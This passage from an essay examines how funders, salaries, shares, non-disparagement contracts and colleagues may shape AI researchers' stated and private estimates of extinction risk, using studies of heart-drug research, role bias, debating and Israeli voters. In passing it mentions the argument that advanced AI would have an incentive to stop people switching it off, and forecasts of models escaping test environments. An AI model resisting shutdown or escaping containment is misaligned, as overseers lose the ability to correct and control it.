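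But the scrupulous participants did offer to take the job in about four cases out of five, even though doing so could save a charity only a fraction of a franc. A researcher who thinks that safety work at a lab could help prevent extinction has a far stronger reason to join. In a result the experiment's designers had not predicted, people in the harmful job paid to limit the damage 34% of the time, while people in a matching beneficial job paid to increase the benefit only 17% of the time. Higher pay for the harmful job may explain part of the gap. Either way, taking a job that others find objectionable is poor evidence that someone doesn't care about its effects.

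### Choice by the funder: the heart-drug case

Funders can also change the balance of opinion in a field by choosing among researchers who already disagree. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) takes its main example from medicine. In the 1970s and 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent heart attacks. In 1989, a large trial found that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

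Cardiologists had disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to test whether patients lived longer, which took years and was expensive. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. With this money, researchers who used the quick method published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

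Morganroth used the same methods before and after he began working with industry. Many of the researchers funded by industry later helped lead the trial that exposed the danger, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies had bought them. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies chose researchers for the views those researchers already held, and that the money then made them influential.

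To check that this could happen without even unconscious bias, they built a computer model of twenty researchers who are trying to find the truth. It works as follows:

1. In each round, every researcher chooses between giving patients a drug and withholding it. Patients do well 45% of the time with the drug and 50% of the time without it, but the researchers don't know these rates. Each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option they currently think is better.
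2. Researchers revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with.
3. Researchers have different methods, and so different ways of deciding what counts as success. Some methods make the drug look better than it is, and others make it look worse.
4. A company funds the researchers whose methods make the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. The money pays for extra trials, for instance 20 or 100 a round.
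5. From time to time a researcher leaves, and a newcomer takes their place. The newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, and researchers who run more trials are more likely to be copied.

Even modest funding made the group less likely to conclude, correctly, that the drug should be withheld, and more funding reduced that likelihood further. The company never altered a result or changed how a researcher interpreted one. It could favour some researchers over others only because their methods already differed.

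### Ten researchers and four grants

The same process can shift opinion about AI risk. Suppose ten researchers study whether AI systems are dangerous. Four design artificial tests to bring out a model's worst behaviour and usually get alarming results, while the other six study how people use models day to day and usually get reassuring ones. Both methods are reasonable. The four testers put the chance of extinction at 20% and the other six put it at 2%, so the average is 9.2%. Each researcher publishes two papers a year.

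A safety funder then awards four grants, always to testers, because its staff think that worst-case behaviour matters most. Each grant pays for two more papers a year. Eventually all ten researchers retire and ten newcomers replace them. The newcomers take up each method, and the estimate that goes with it, in proportion to the number of papers that use it. Rounded to whole people, the field changes like this:

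| Generation | Testers among the ten | Share of papers by testers | Average extinction estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 57% | 9.2% |
| Second | 6 | 71% | 12.8% |
| Third | 7 | 79% | 14.6% |

No researcher has changed their method or estimate, and every grantee can truthfully say that the money didn't influence them. Without the grants, each generation would still have about four testers. If a company gave the same four grants to researchers who study everyday use, the number of testers would fall from four to three in the second generation, and the average estimate would fall to 7.4%.

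A neutral funder can make this worse. Suppose a government agency with no opinion about AI funds two more papers a year for anyone who already publishes at least three. In the first generation, only the four people with safety grants qualify. Testers then write 24 of the field's 36 papers, or 67% instead of 57%, because the agency has mistaken the effect of the first grant for merit. Likewise, in Holman and Bruner's model, independent grants for the most productive researchers made the group less accurate when the funder counted company-funded trials, and more accurate when it didn't. Many of the industry-funded heart researchers also held government grants.

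The example exaggerates some things, since real researchers change their methods and read results that don't suit them. But AI may be more exposed to this kind of selection than cardiology was. In Holman and Bruner's model, the field stays the same size and newcomers arrive slowly. A fast-growing field takes in many newcomers at once, so a funder that pays for their training doesn't need to wait for anyone to retire. Cardiologists could also eventually count deaths in a trial, but nobody can run a trial of whether AI causes extinction, so a mistaken consensus about it could last much longer.

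### Whether funders and labs select on views about risk

A funder can favour people with high estimates of extinction risk without asking for their estimates. Applicants to a safety funder have to explain how their project would reduce the risks of advanced AI. Someone who thinks those risks are negligible will find this hard to do sincerely and may not apply.

The strength of this filter depends on what the funder pays for. A project to make AI systems follow instructions more reliably is useful whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 30%, so researchers with either view could propose it. A project to plan for an AI takeover mostly attracts people who think a takeover is fairly likely. A safety funder that supports the first kind of work will probably have grantees whose views are closer to those of the rest of the field than one that supports only the second.

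Anthropic's interview question about its shares falling to zero tests whether a candidate would put safety before money. A candidate who puts the risk of extinction at 5% could give a better answer than one who puts it at 40% but still wants the shares. In the pay rule, the question mostly measures *θ*, how much the candidate minds doing harm, and only indirectly measures how harmful they think AI is. It probably raises the average extinction estimate among the people Anthropic hires, but by less than asking for the estimate would.

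Safety funders may also reject people for being too alarmed. Elmore of PauseAI US alleges that Coefficient Giving does this. If she is right, the funder screens out both people who worry too little and people whose remedies are too radical. But a funder could also reject a campaign to halt AI development because it doubts the campaign will work.

Published criteria can't show how often funders favor applicants who share their assumptions, because two reviewers can apply the same criteria and still each prefer proposals that start from their own assumptions, without noticing it. Estimates of extinction risk from everyone who applied, including those who were rejected, would be more useful. If successful and unsuccessful applicants had similar estimates, the funder's choices would not explain why its grantees are worried. The explanation would have to be who applied or what happened to them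 afterwards.

The number of funders also matters. If twenty funders of similar size have different tastes, a researcher rejected by one can apply to the others, and the funders' preferences partly cancel out. No funder of similar size offsets Coefficient Giving's preferences, so a mild preference there could affect the field more than a strong one at a small foundation.

### Exit changes the average

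An organisation's average view can change when people leave, even if no one who stays changes their mind. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, of whom 30 put the chance of extinction at 30% and 70 put it at 5%. The average is 12.5%. If 15 of the more worried researchers resign, the average among the remaining 85 falls to 9.4%. If 15 of the less worried ones resign instead, it rises to 13.8%. A journalist who surveyed the lab before and after the more worried researchers resigned might wrongly conclude that working there makes people complacent.

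The change in the average equals the ratio of leavers to stayers multiplied by the gap between the old average and the leavers' average. In the first case, that is 15/85 × (12.5 − 30), a fall of about 3.1 percentage points.

The leavers can also lower the average at the organisation they join. Suppose the 15 worried researchers go to a safety nonprofit where 20 people put the risk at 40% on average. The newcomers are more worried than most of their old colleagues but less worried, on average, than their new ones, so the nonprofit's average falls from 40% to about 36%. The average is now lower at both organisations, although none of the 120 people involved has changed their mind.

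The formula also shows that a few resignations could make a lab's safety team much less worried on average while barely changing the average across the company. If the average risk estimate among Anthropic's 5,300 employees were 10% and ten people who put the risk at 80% left, the company average would fall by only 0.13 percentage points. If those ten people belonged to a safety team of 40 with an average of 30%, the average among the remaining 30 would be about 13%.

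In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey of AI researchers, 31% of all respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on weapons that kill without human control, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Far fewer would probably leave in practice, because saying this in a survey risks nothing and a threat to resign can end in a compromise. Such weapons are also a more definite wrong than a disputed risk of extinction. Researchers might worry about their employer's research for years without any single decision prompting them to leave.

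Studies of other workplaces disagree about whether misfits leave. Billsberry describes a study of 939 executives at American banks, in which those who differed most from the rest of their management team in things like age and education, not opinions, were more likely to leave. A study of four British organisations found that senior managers were no more alike in personality than their juniors, though they should have been if misfits had been leaving over the years.

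People can also leave because they have become less worried. An employee of a safety nonprofit who comes to think that AI is fairly safe loses the main reason to accept the job's lower pay. If such people usually leave, the nonprofit's staff will appear uniformly worried in every survey, even if working there makes some of them less worried. Similarly, a lab's staff can appear calm because people who became alarmed by working there have left.

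### Why a clean record is not enough

Funding can make a view prominent even if the researcher held it before being paid. Researchers accused of bias often reply that their views came first, and Alexander makes this argument for Amodei, who he says was worried about AI before Anthropic existed. Morganroth could have said the same about his views on heart drugs, but the companies' money still helped to mislead cardiology.

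The usual safeguards deal mainly with funders' influence on the researchers they pay. Holman and Bruner discuss guidelines for scientists who accept industry funding, which recommend protecting whistle-blowers, guaranteeing the freedom to publish and having an independent third party oversee the work. In the heart-drug case, a whistle-blower would have had nothing to reveal, because the companies had only paid for more of the research that suited them. Critics of the drugs attended conferences, and the American drug regulator oversaw the process.

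Researchers may find congenial funders, and funders may change researchers' minds, but money can also shift a field's opinion without changing the mind of anyone who receives it. This can still harm other people's judgement. In Holman and Bruner's model, unfunded researchers learn from the results that the company pays for, and newcomers copy the methods of the most productive people. By the mid-1980s, heart researchers with no industry money were also using the quick method. Similarly, someone who has never had a grant from a safety funder or a salary from a lab may have formed a view of AI risk from research that one of them paid for.

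## How pay and workplace could change what researchers believe

Lawyers tend to overrate their side's chances in the cases they work on. The work may have changed what they believe, but Spamann (2020) points out in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that lawyers also choose which side to work for. A defence lawyer who doubts the police, for example, may have had those doubts before taking the job.

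Employers and funders could change what a researcher believes by giving her a financial stake, having her argue for one side, surrounding her with like-minded colleagues, or showing her things that outsiders don't see. An experiment can separate this influence from self-selection by randomly assigning the money or the role. Nobody can randomly assign AI researchers' careers, so the best evidence comes from studies of voters, law students and competitive debaters.

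### Financial stakes

A financial stake gives people a reason to hope that one answer is right. Most people can't decide to believe what suits them, so the hope has to affect their beliefs through how they handle evidence. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company might spend an afternoon looking for mistakes in a paper that predicts disaster, then accept a reassuring paper after reading its summary. Someone with a safety grant could do the reverse. This is called motivated reasoning, and either researcher could do it while honestly thinking they had weighed both papers.

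Owning something can also change what people pay attention to. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) tested how investments affected Israeli voters. About six weeks before the March 2015 election, they randomly chose 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish Israelis to receive investments, or vouchers to buy them, worth about $50 or $100. Most of the investments tracked Israeli or Palestinian companies and share indices. Each week the investors could trade up to a tenth of their holdings, and they lost that tenth if they entered no decision. The other 309 people received nothing. Jha and Shayo used separate, anonymous surveys to ask everyone about politics. When they asked the investors what researchers could learn from the study, only one mentioned the election.

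The investments changed how people voted. Parties on the left, which wanted to restart peace talks with the Palestinians, won 30.9% of the group that was offered investments and 24.8% of the other group. Parties on the right, which were sceptical of talks, won 31.2% of the group that was offered investments and 35.8% of the other group. The difference on the right is less certain because it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A year later, 943 of the participants said how they would vote if there were an election that day, and most of the shift remained.

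Self-interest doesn't seem to explain the shift in votes, even though progress towards peace tends to raise share prices. Jha and Shayo had cashed out about a third of the investors just before the election, and their votes shifted at least as much as those of people who still held investments. The effect of $100 was also not clearly larger than that of $50. The investors seem to have started looking at the country differently. They read more financial news, knew more about how the stock market had been doing, and expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy, though not for their own finances. This change was clear only among people who hadn't recently traded shares, and it accounts for only about 16% of the shift in votes, so much of the effect remains unexplained.

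If AI shares work in the same way, selling them would not undo their effect on the owner's views. A rule that made researchers sell their shares before advising a government would remove the financial incentive but not the habit of following the AI business. It is also hard to guess whether owning shares would make researchers more or less worried about AI risk, since someone who follows the business closely will read about accidents and lawsuits as well as profits.

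The experiment is weak evidence of how direct self-interest affects beliefs, because the stakes were about a day's average wage. Larger sums probably have more effect, and the effect should depend on the form they take. A belief costs someone money only if they act on it, so money should most strongly influence beliefs that would oblige a person to give up income or wealth.

An engineer who earns $400,000 at a frontier lab and could earn $150,000 at a university would lose $250,000 a year if she decided the lab shouldn't exist and left. She could keep her salary while believing that AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone if she also believed that the lab's safety work was the best defence. Her salary therefore gives her a stronger incentive to think well of her work than to give a low estimate of extinction risk.

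A renewable grant can influence a researcher's estimate of AI risk. Ines, the hypothetical grantee, has two years of funding to plan for an AI takeover. If she concludes after one year that the risk is negligible, she has no case for renewal. The pressure to see a serious risk should be weak just after an award and strong as the money runs out. It should also be weaker for a grantee whose project would be useful at any level of risk.

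Shares can create a financial incentive that outlasts the job. A former employee with $2 million in shares would lose $1 million if a law to slow AI development halved their price. This gives her a financial reason to think the law unnecessary, even if she believes that AI is very dangerous. A survey that asked only for extinction estimates could miss the effects of salaries and shares, which bear more directly on what researchers think of their employers and of regulation.

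### Arguing for a side

People who have to argue for a position tend to become more convinced of it. They look harder for arguments on their own side, find more of them, and judge the question by what they found without correcting for the one-sided search.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe a series of experiments on this effect. Pairs of students read the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist suing a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before trying to settle, each predicted how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and earned a reward if the guess was close. The motorcyclists' predictions were on average almost twice the drivers'. Pairs whose predictions were far apart were also much less likely to settle, although delay cost both students money.

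In a 1995 experiment by the same three researchers and Colin Camerer, some pairs learned their roles before they read the case and others learned them afterwards. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern but a substantially smaller effect. People seem to interpret evidence to suit their role as they read it. If so, a graduate who first reads about AI risk after joining a lab or a safety nonprofit should be easier to sway than one who studied the arguments before applying.

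Warning people about the bias did not reduce it. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Making them write down the weaknesses in their own case did reduce the bias. It cut the average gap between the two predictions from about $21,800 to $4,700 and raised the share of pairs who settled from 65% to 96%.

The effect also appears quickly. Spamann had 391 law students act out a Supreme Court case about insider trading, with each assigned essentially at random to argue for the government, argue for the defendant, or play the judge. Most had their role for 40 minutes or less. More than half of the students on the government's side then predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth on the defendant's side. A reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer", shown to half of the students in two of the classes, made no detectable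 difference.

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied people who argue as a serious hobby, rather than students playing unfamiliar parts. At four international debating competitions, 473 debaters from 58 countries were randomly assigned to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting free movement in the European Union. They had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. Just before speaking, they judged whether relevant factual statements were true and estimated how likely their side was to win most of the other debates on the same motion. Accurate answers improved their chances of winning a cash prize.

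The two sides were already 7 percentage points apart on the facts and 6 points apart on who would win elsewhere. Each gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the average effect across all the measures was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Debaters also divided money between charities. The side they were arguing for made no clear difference to the split before the debate and a small difference afterwards. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect.

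Hearing the other side for an hour didn't close the gaps either, although the debaters could list more opposing arguments afterwards. At the two competitions where Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the facts again on the second day, about 80% of the gap remained.

Many AI researchers argue for a position as part of their work. An employee who writes the case for releasing a model has to explain why it is safe enough, and a grantee applying for renewal has to explain why the danger deserves more money. But two people in the same company can argue for opposite sides. A researcher whose job is to find dangerous behaviour in a model before release has to argue that the model is unsafe. If arguing for a position changes what she believes, it should make her more worried, even if the company would prefer otherwise.

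### Colleagues

People also move towards the views of those around them. They may want to fit in, they may hear mostly one set of arguments, or they may reason that intelligent colleagues who have thought about a question are probably at least partly right.

Suppose that each month a researcher gives 90% of the weight to her own estimate and 10% to the average of her colleagues' estimates:

new estimate = 0.9 × own estimate + 0.1 × colleagues' average

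If Ines starts at 5% in a safety organisation where the average is 30%, she reaches 7.5% after one month, about 23% after a year and 28% after two. If she had started at 30% and joined a lab team that averaged 5%, and had been equally open to persuasion there, she would have dropped to about 12% in a year.

Whether this is reasonable depends on how her colleagues reached their views. Agreement among ten of them is good evidence if they studied the question separately, but worth little more than one opinion if nine got their number from the tenth. Ines and her colleagues probably can't tell which happened.

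A researcher's beliefs are influenced by the colleagues she talks to, who may not be typical of the whole organisation. If the average estimate of AI risk is 10% across a company but 30% on its safety team, a newcomer who starts at 15% should become more worried if she joins the safety team and less worried if she joins the sales department.

Convergence should also affect researchers' estimates differently from a financial stake. Owning shares in a company should push researchers in roughly the same direction. Colleagues should raise the estimates of newcomers who start below the team's average and lower the estimates of those who start above it. To show convergence, the whole team's answers have to become less spread out. Movement by individual newcomers isn't enough, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has influenced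 them.

The debating competitions are the closest experimental evidence, though the participants were opponents, not colleagues. Before the debates, the factual beliefs of people whose politics suited the motion were 4.6 points more favourable to it than those of people whose politics didn't. After an hour of argument, the difference was 1.4 points. Listening to people who disagreed seems to have narrowed this political gap, while the gap created by assigning people to sides persisted. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the debate kept reinforcing debaters' assigned side but not their politics, because many were arguing against their own political views.

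By analogy, a worried researcher might moderate her views in a university department where opinions are mixed. She would be less likely to in an organisation whose staff all spend their working days making the same case to outsiders.

### New information

Some jobs give researchers better evidence. Staff at a frontier lab can use models that the public hasn't seen, and may see whether a safety measure works long before anyone writes about it. Safety researchers read more of the arguments for expecting a catastrophe than most others in their field do. Either group could change its mind because of what it has seen or read.

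Pay and workplace could influence the beliefs of many AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 experts, found that many didn't know specific AI safety concepts, although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The survey also linked unfamiliarity with AI safety to lack of concern. The experts' views fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they can't.

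The best evidence that arguments alone can persuade AI researchers comes from interviews by Vael Gates. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, choosing all but five from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates presented two arguments: first, that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous, and second, that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment. At some point during the interview, 55 of the 97 called the first argument valid, including 30 who had never heard of alignment.

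Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. Those who had reported changing their minds during the interview were more likely to report a lasting effect. The follow-up was before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so ChatGPT can't explain the answers.

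These results show that an hour of argument can affect what researchers believe without any change of employer, but not by how much. The same person made the arguments and asked whether they had worked, which may have encouraged polite answers. There was no comparison group, and nobody gave an extinction estimate both before and after. A "lasting effect" could even mean that someone had looked into the arguments and rejected them.

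*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares attendees' answers before and after a discussion at Harvard University. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. The reported strength of evidence for this result, 512 to 1, is what nine rises and no falls would produce, so this group was probably small. Its members had also chosen to attend, and they answered while the event was fresh in their minds. Attendees also became more confident on average, including those whose estimates hadn't changed, so a discussion can make people surer of an estimate without giving them a reason to revise it.

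### Telling learning from bias

A researcher who joins a lab and becomes less worried about AI risk might have learned something reassuring or might be rationalising her salary. The same doubt applies to a researcher who joins a safety nonprofit and becomes more worried. The change counts as learning if the same evidence would produce it in a competent person with no stake or role in the matter, and as bias if it depends on the stake or role.

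The two sides in Spamann's classroom couldn't both be right, because the case had only one true probability of success. Both had read the same materials, so the difference between them had to be bias. Disagreement among AI researchers doesn't prove bias in the same way, because lab staff, academics and safety grantees see different evidence. If they disagree, at least one group must be wrong, but it may lack information rather than be biased.

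However, if a researcher becomes less worried about AI risk because of what she learned at a lab, she should stay less worried after she leaves. If her salary or colleagues caused the change, her old view should gradually return.

Bias can last too. In Engel and Glöckner's *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2013), people who had acted as prosecutors or defence lawyers still made biased predictions after giving up the role, even though they expected a substantial payment for accuracy. A person who reinterpreted the evidence to fit a conclusion may keep that interpretation. Habit can have the same effect. Jha and Shayo consider whether some of their investors still supported the left a year later only because they had voted for it once. Real learning can also go out of date, since someone who left a lab two years ago has no first-hand knowledge of its current models. If a researcher's view returns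 to its old level within weeks of leaving, that is therefore good evidence against learning, unless the new job has supplied new information. The evidence for learning is much weaker when the view lasts.

If lab staff changed their views because they learned something, outsiders should also change theirs once the information is public. Suppose staff at a lab put the risk at 20% after seeing an unreleased model, while comparable academics put it at 10%. If the lab releases the model and the academics move to 18%, the staff had probably learned something. If the academics try the model thoroughly and stay at 10%, bias becomes a more likely explanation for the staff's higher estimate.

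Gates's interviews are a rough version of this test for the arguments that safety researchers read. More than half of the interviewees, most of them from outside that field, accepted one of its central arguments on hearing it, so part of the specialists' worry probably comes from arguments that other people also find convincing. But the interviews tested only one direction. A capable sceptic might have been just as persuasive given an hour with safety researchers, and a fair test would present each group's best arguments to the other. Outsiders can also pick up a bias along with the evidence, as cardiologists with no industry money did when they adopted the drug companies' preferred method.

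The last prediction is that learning should make people's forecasts more accurate. The debating competitions show how to check this. If a debater gave a statement a probability of *p*, the chance of winning the prize was

1 − (*R* − *p*)²

where *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Someone who gave a true statement 80% had a 96% chance of winning, and someone who gave it 40% had a 64% chance. The debaters' average chance was about 65.5%, compared with 69.3% for the competitions' judges, who answered the same questions but had no side to argue. Taking a side seems to have made people less accurate, although the judges were also more experienced. (Both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time, which guarantees a 75% chance.)

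Nobody can score an extinction estimate in this way. Researchers could instead forecast events that can be checked within a year or two, such as whether a model will pass a difficult test or escape from its test environment. If people became better at such forecasts after joining a lab, they would have learned something about AI, but they would not necessarily have become better judges of extinction risk. The investors in Jha and Shayo's study knew more about the stock market's recent performance but were no better informed about unemployment or inflation. A lab researcher could likewise learn how fast models are improving while becoming too optimistic about whether anyone can control them.

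Learning and bias can also occur together. A researcher who reads fifty sound arguments for danger and five for safety learns from all of them but may still end up with a distorted view. The exercise from the motorcycle case could help detect this. Researchers would give an estimate, write down the main weaknesses in their own position, and then estimate again. If safety grantees and lab employees moved much closer together, each group had probably been neglecting arguments it already knew. Differences that come from knowledge of an unreleased model should remain after the exercise. However, asking people to criticise their position hints that they ought to change it, so some might move their estimates to please whoever is asking.

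### From students and voters to AI experts

The shifts in these experiments look small compared with some of the differences between groups of AI researchers. A 7-point gap between two sides of a debate means each side moved about 3.5 points from the middle. Moving from 50% to 53.5% multiplies the odds by 1.15, and the same increase in odds would raise an extinction estimate from 5% to 5.7%. Going from 5%, the median for AI researchers in 2023, to 25%, the median for the safety leaders surveyed in 2026, would take about thirteen such shifts, because the odds have to grow more than sixfold.

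Arguing for the same side every day might move a researcher many steps, but the effect also wears off. If each day adds one step and a fifth of the accumulated effect disappears overnight, as in the debates, the total levels off at about five steps, enough to raise an estimate of 5% to just under 10%. These assumptions are crude, since nobody has followed the effect of arguing over several years. Arguing for a side seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between the safety leaders and the field, but it could easily explain a difference of two or three percentage points between employers.

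Experts may be harder to sway than students. Among the debaters, those with more experience showed about half as much bias on the facts as the rest. But they were as biased as everyone else about their own side's chances of winning other debates. This suggests that expertise protects people better on questions with a definite answer than on matters of judgement, and extinction estimates are mostly judgement. The bias also varied widely between motions, so an average over nineteen of them is a poor guide to other subjects.

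Experience corrects a bias only if people find out they were wrong and blame themselves for it. Babcock and colleagues doubt that even lawyers do this, because a lawyer who loses can blame the judge. AI researchers get no comparable ruling on whether their views about AI risk are right. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also review a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found a self-serving bias among people who bargain over real contracts.

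Large stakes are harder to study, because few researchers can afford to give people life-changing sums at random. Schwardmann and colleagues cite one study that came close, in which a near-random process gave some squatters legal title to their land. The new owners came to view free markets more favourably than the squatters who got no title. Land is a much bigger stake than $100 of shares, and perhaps a better comparison for an employee whose shares have made her a millionaire. But owning a home also changes people's daily experience of property and markets, so the new owners may have been learning as well as rationalising.

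Some AI researchers have defended a position in public for a decade, but nobody in these experiments had. A public record probably makes a researcher's position harder to shift, whoever pays her. Jha and Shayo recruited extra swing voters, and most of the people who changed sides moved only from the right to the centre or from the centre to the left. Religious and ultra-Orthodox voters, who overwhelmingly support religious parties, showed no clear change in how they voted, but their attitudes towards concessions for peace shifted about as much as everyone else's. A researcher with a long public record might likewise change her mind about the danger of AI without changing her public position.

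## How pay and contracts could change what researchers say

Researchers can change what they say about AI risk without changing what they believe. A lab employee who privately puts the chance of extinction at 30% might tell a journalist that the risks are manageable, because she is afraid of losing her shares. In the case where Ines writes 30% while believing 5%, she overstates the risk instead.

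Much of this pressure leads researchers to stay silent rather than lie. A contract can forbid a researcher to criticise a former employer, but it rarely requires her to praise it. Loyalty has a similar effect even without money at stake, since someone who likes her colleagues may raise doubts in a meeting but not in public. Confidentiality rules can allow a researcher to say she is worried but not to describe the test result that worried her, which makes her sound less convincing.

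A grant applicant has to explain why her work matters. If her project is about making AI systems more reliable, she might tell a safety funder that it could help prevent an AI takeover, and tell a company that it could reduce costly mistakes. Both descriptions could be true, and neither would show which problem she cares about more.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) sets out four conditions that must hold for people to distort their answers to sensitive questions. They must have a person or organisation in mind, believe it could find out what they said, believe they know which answer it prefers, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. A lab employee who criticises her company to a reporter under her own name probably meets all four. If she answers a survey that she trusts to be anonymous, she doesn't meet the second, because she doesn't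 believe the company could find out what she said.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars. Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in a Vox report, which Willison (2024) quotes.

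Piper's second report, quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, describes how OpenAI pressured former employees to sign. In two cases the documents expired after seven days, leaving little time to find a lawyer. Most signed. When one former employee refused the first agreement and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead told him it could prevent him from selling them. Kokotajlo also refused to sign.

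After the first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He apologised for the provision and said he hadn't known about it. Vox then obtained documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers that threatened former employees' equity, as Gizmodo reported.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also released most of them from the ban on criticism and promised to drop it from future exit paperwork. The ban remained only where both sides had promised not to disparage each other. The biographical page *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* says that Kokotajlo kept his shares. But people who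 had signed earlier couldn't have known that OpenAI would back down.

A secret agreement of this kind makes silence misleading. Suppose 100 people leave a company, and 40 of them are worried about its approach to safety. If they are free to talk, half of the worried people speak up and the public hears 20 warnings. Under a secret agreement, only two do. An outsider who doesn't know about the agreement, and assumes that half of all worried leavers speak up, will conclude that only four were worried. An outsider who knows about it will learn almost nothing from the silence, because 38 of the 98 silent people are worried, about the same proportion as among all 100.

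The OpenAI agreement probably suppressed criticism of the company more than it lowered extinction estimates. A former employee could have said in a survey that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone without disparaging OpenAI. It is also unclear how many signers had anything critical to say. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a judge for permission to submit a brief accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots (Fortune, 2025). Some might have spoken sooner without the agreement, but they might also not have formed their objections until later.

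Even without such a clause, former staff who still hold shares in a company can have a reason to be careful, because a public warning could lower the value of those shares. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in July 2026 that locked-up shares in the company were a "huge proportion" of his net worth.

### What lab staff say openly and in private

It seems unlikely that a lab salary generally stops people from admitting they are afraid, since many employees of frontier labs warn publicly about AI. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the risk that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Some signers added stronger comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote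 that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to slow down to survive.

However, the signers weren't defying their employers. Anthropic's chief executive signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A junior employee had little reason to expect punishment for agreeing with the boss, and might have felt pressure to sign. The statement also contained no estimate of extinction risk and no criticism of any particular company.

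Nearly a quarter of the signers still hid their names: 267 of 1,134 are anonymous in the 28 July copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some may have feared their employer, but others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers. The 533 signers from Anthropic were equal to about a tenth of the workforce it had when it went public in November. The other nine-tenths may have disagreed, worried about the consequences of signing, or not got round to it.

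A letter in February 2026 was a better test of whether staff would put pressure on their employers. In it, workers at Google and OpenAI urged the companies' leaders to reject the Pentagon's demands over the military use of AI. More than 160 people from Google had signed when Axios reported on it in *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The organisers verified signatures but allowed people to remain anonymous. The signatories warned that the Pentagon could divide the companies only "if none of us know where the others stand". The same problem can arise within a company, where worried employees who each think they are alone may all stay quiet and take one another's silence as confirmation.

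Lab employees seem to criticize their employers more harshly in private. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that some insiders wanted to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

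Some staff express similar fears about the technology in public. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead had written under his own name that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The private comments differ most from the July statement in their accusations against executives. This suggests that lab employees' public estimates of AI risk may be fairly honest, while their public praise for their own company's safety work deserves more suspicion.

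The comparison is rough because the two dozen people who talked to reporters aren't a random sample of the thousands of employees. Worried employees have more reason to contact a journalist. Employees who think the danger is exaggerated may also keep quiet when their chief executive is warning about it, but reporters have little reason to write about them.

Fortune (2026) quoted another claim in September, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If senior staff do express more concern, they may have seen more worrying evidence. They may also find it safer to admit their concern, in which case junior staff could be just as worried but say less.

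### Pressure on grantees to sound worried

A grantee who applies for renewal, like Ines, has an incentive to say what the funder wants to hear, because the grant ends unless the funder renews it. This pressure could be stronger than in a company, where a salary usually continues unless something goes wrong.

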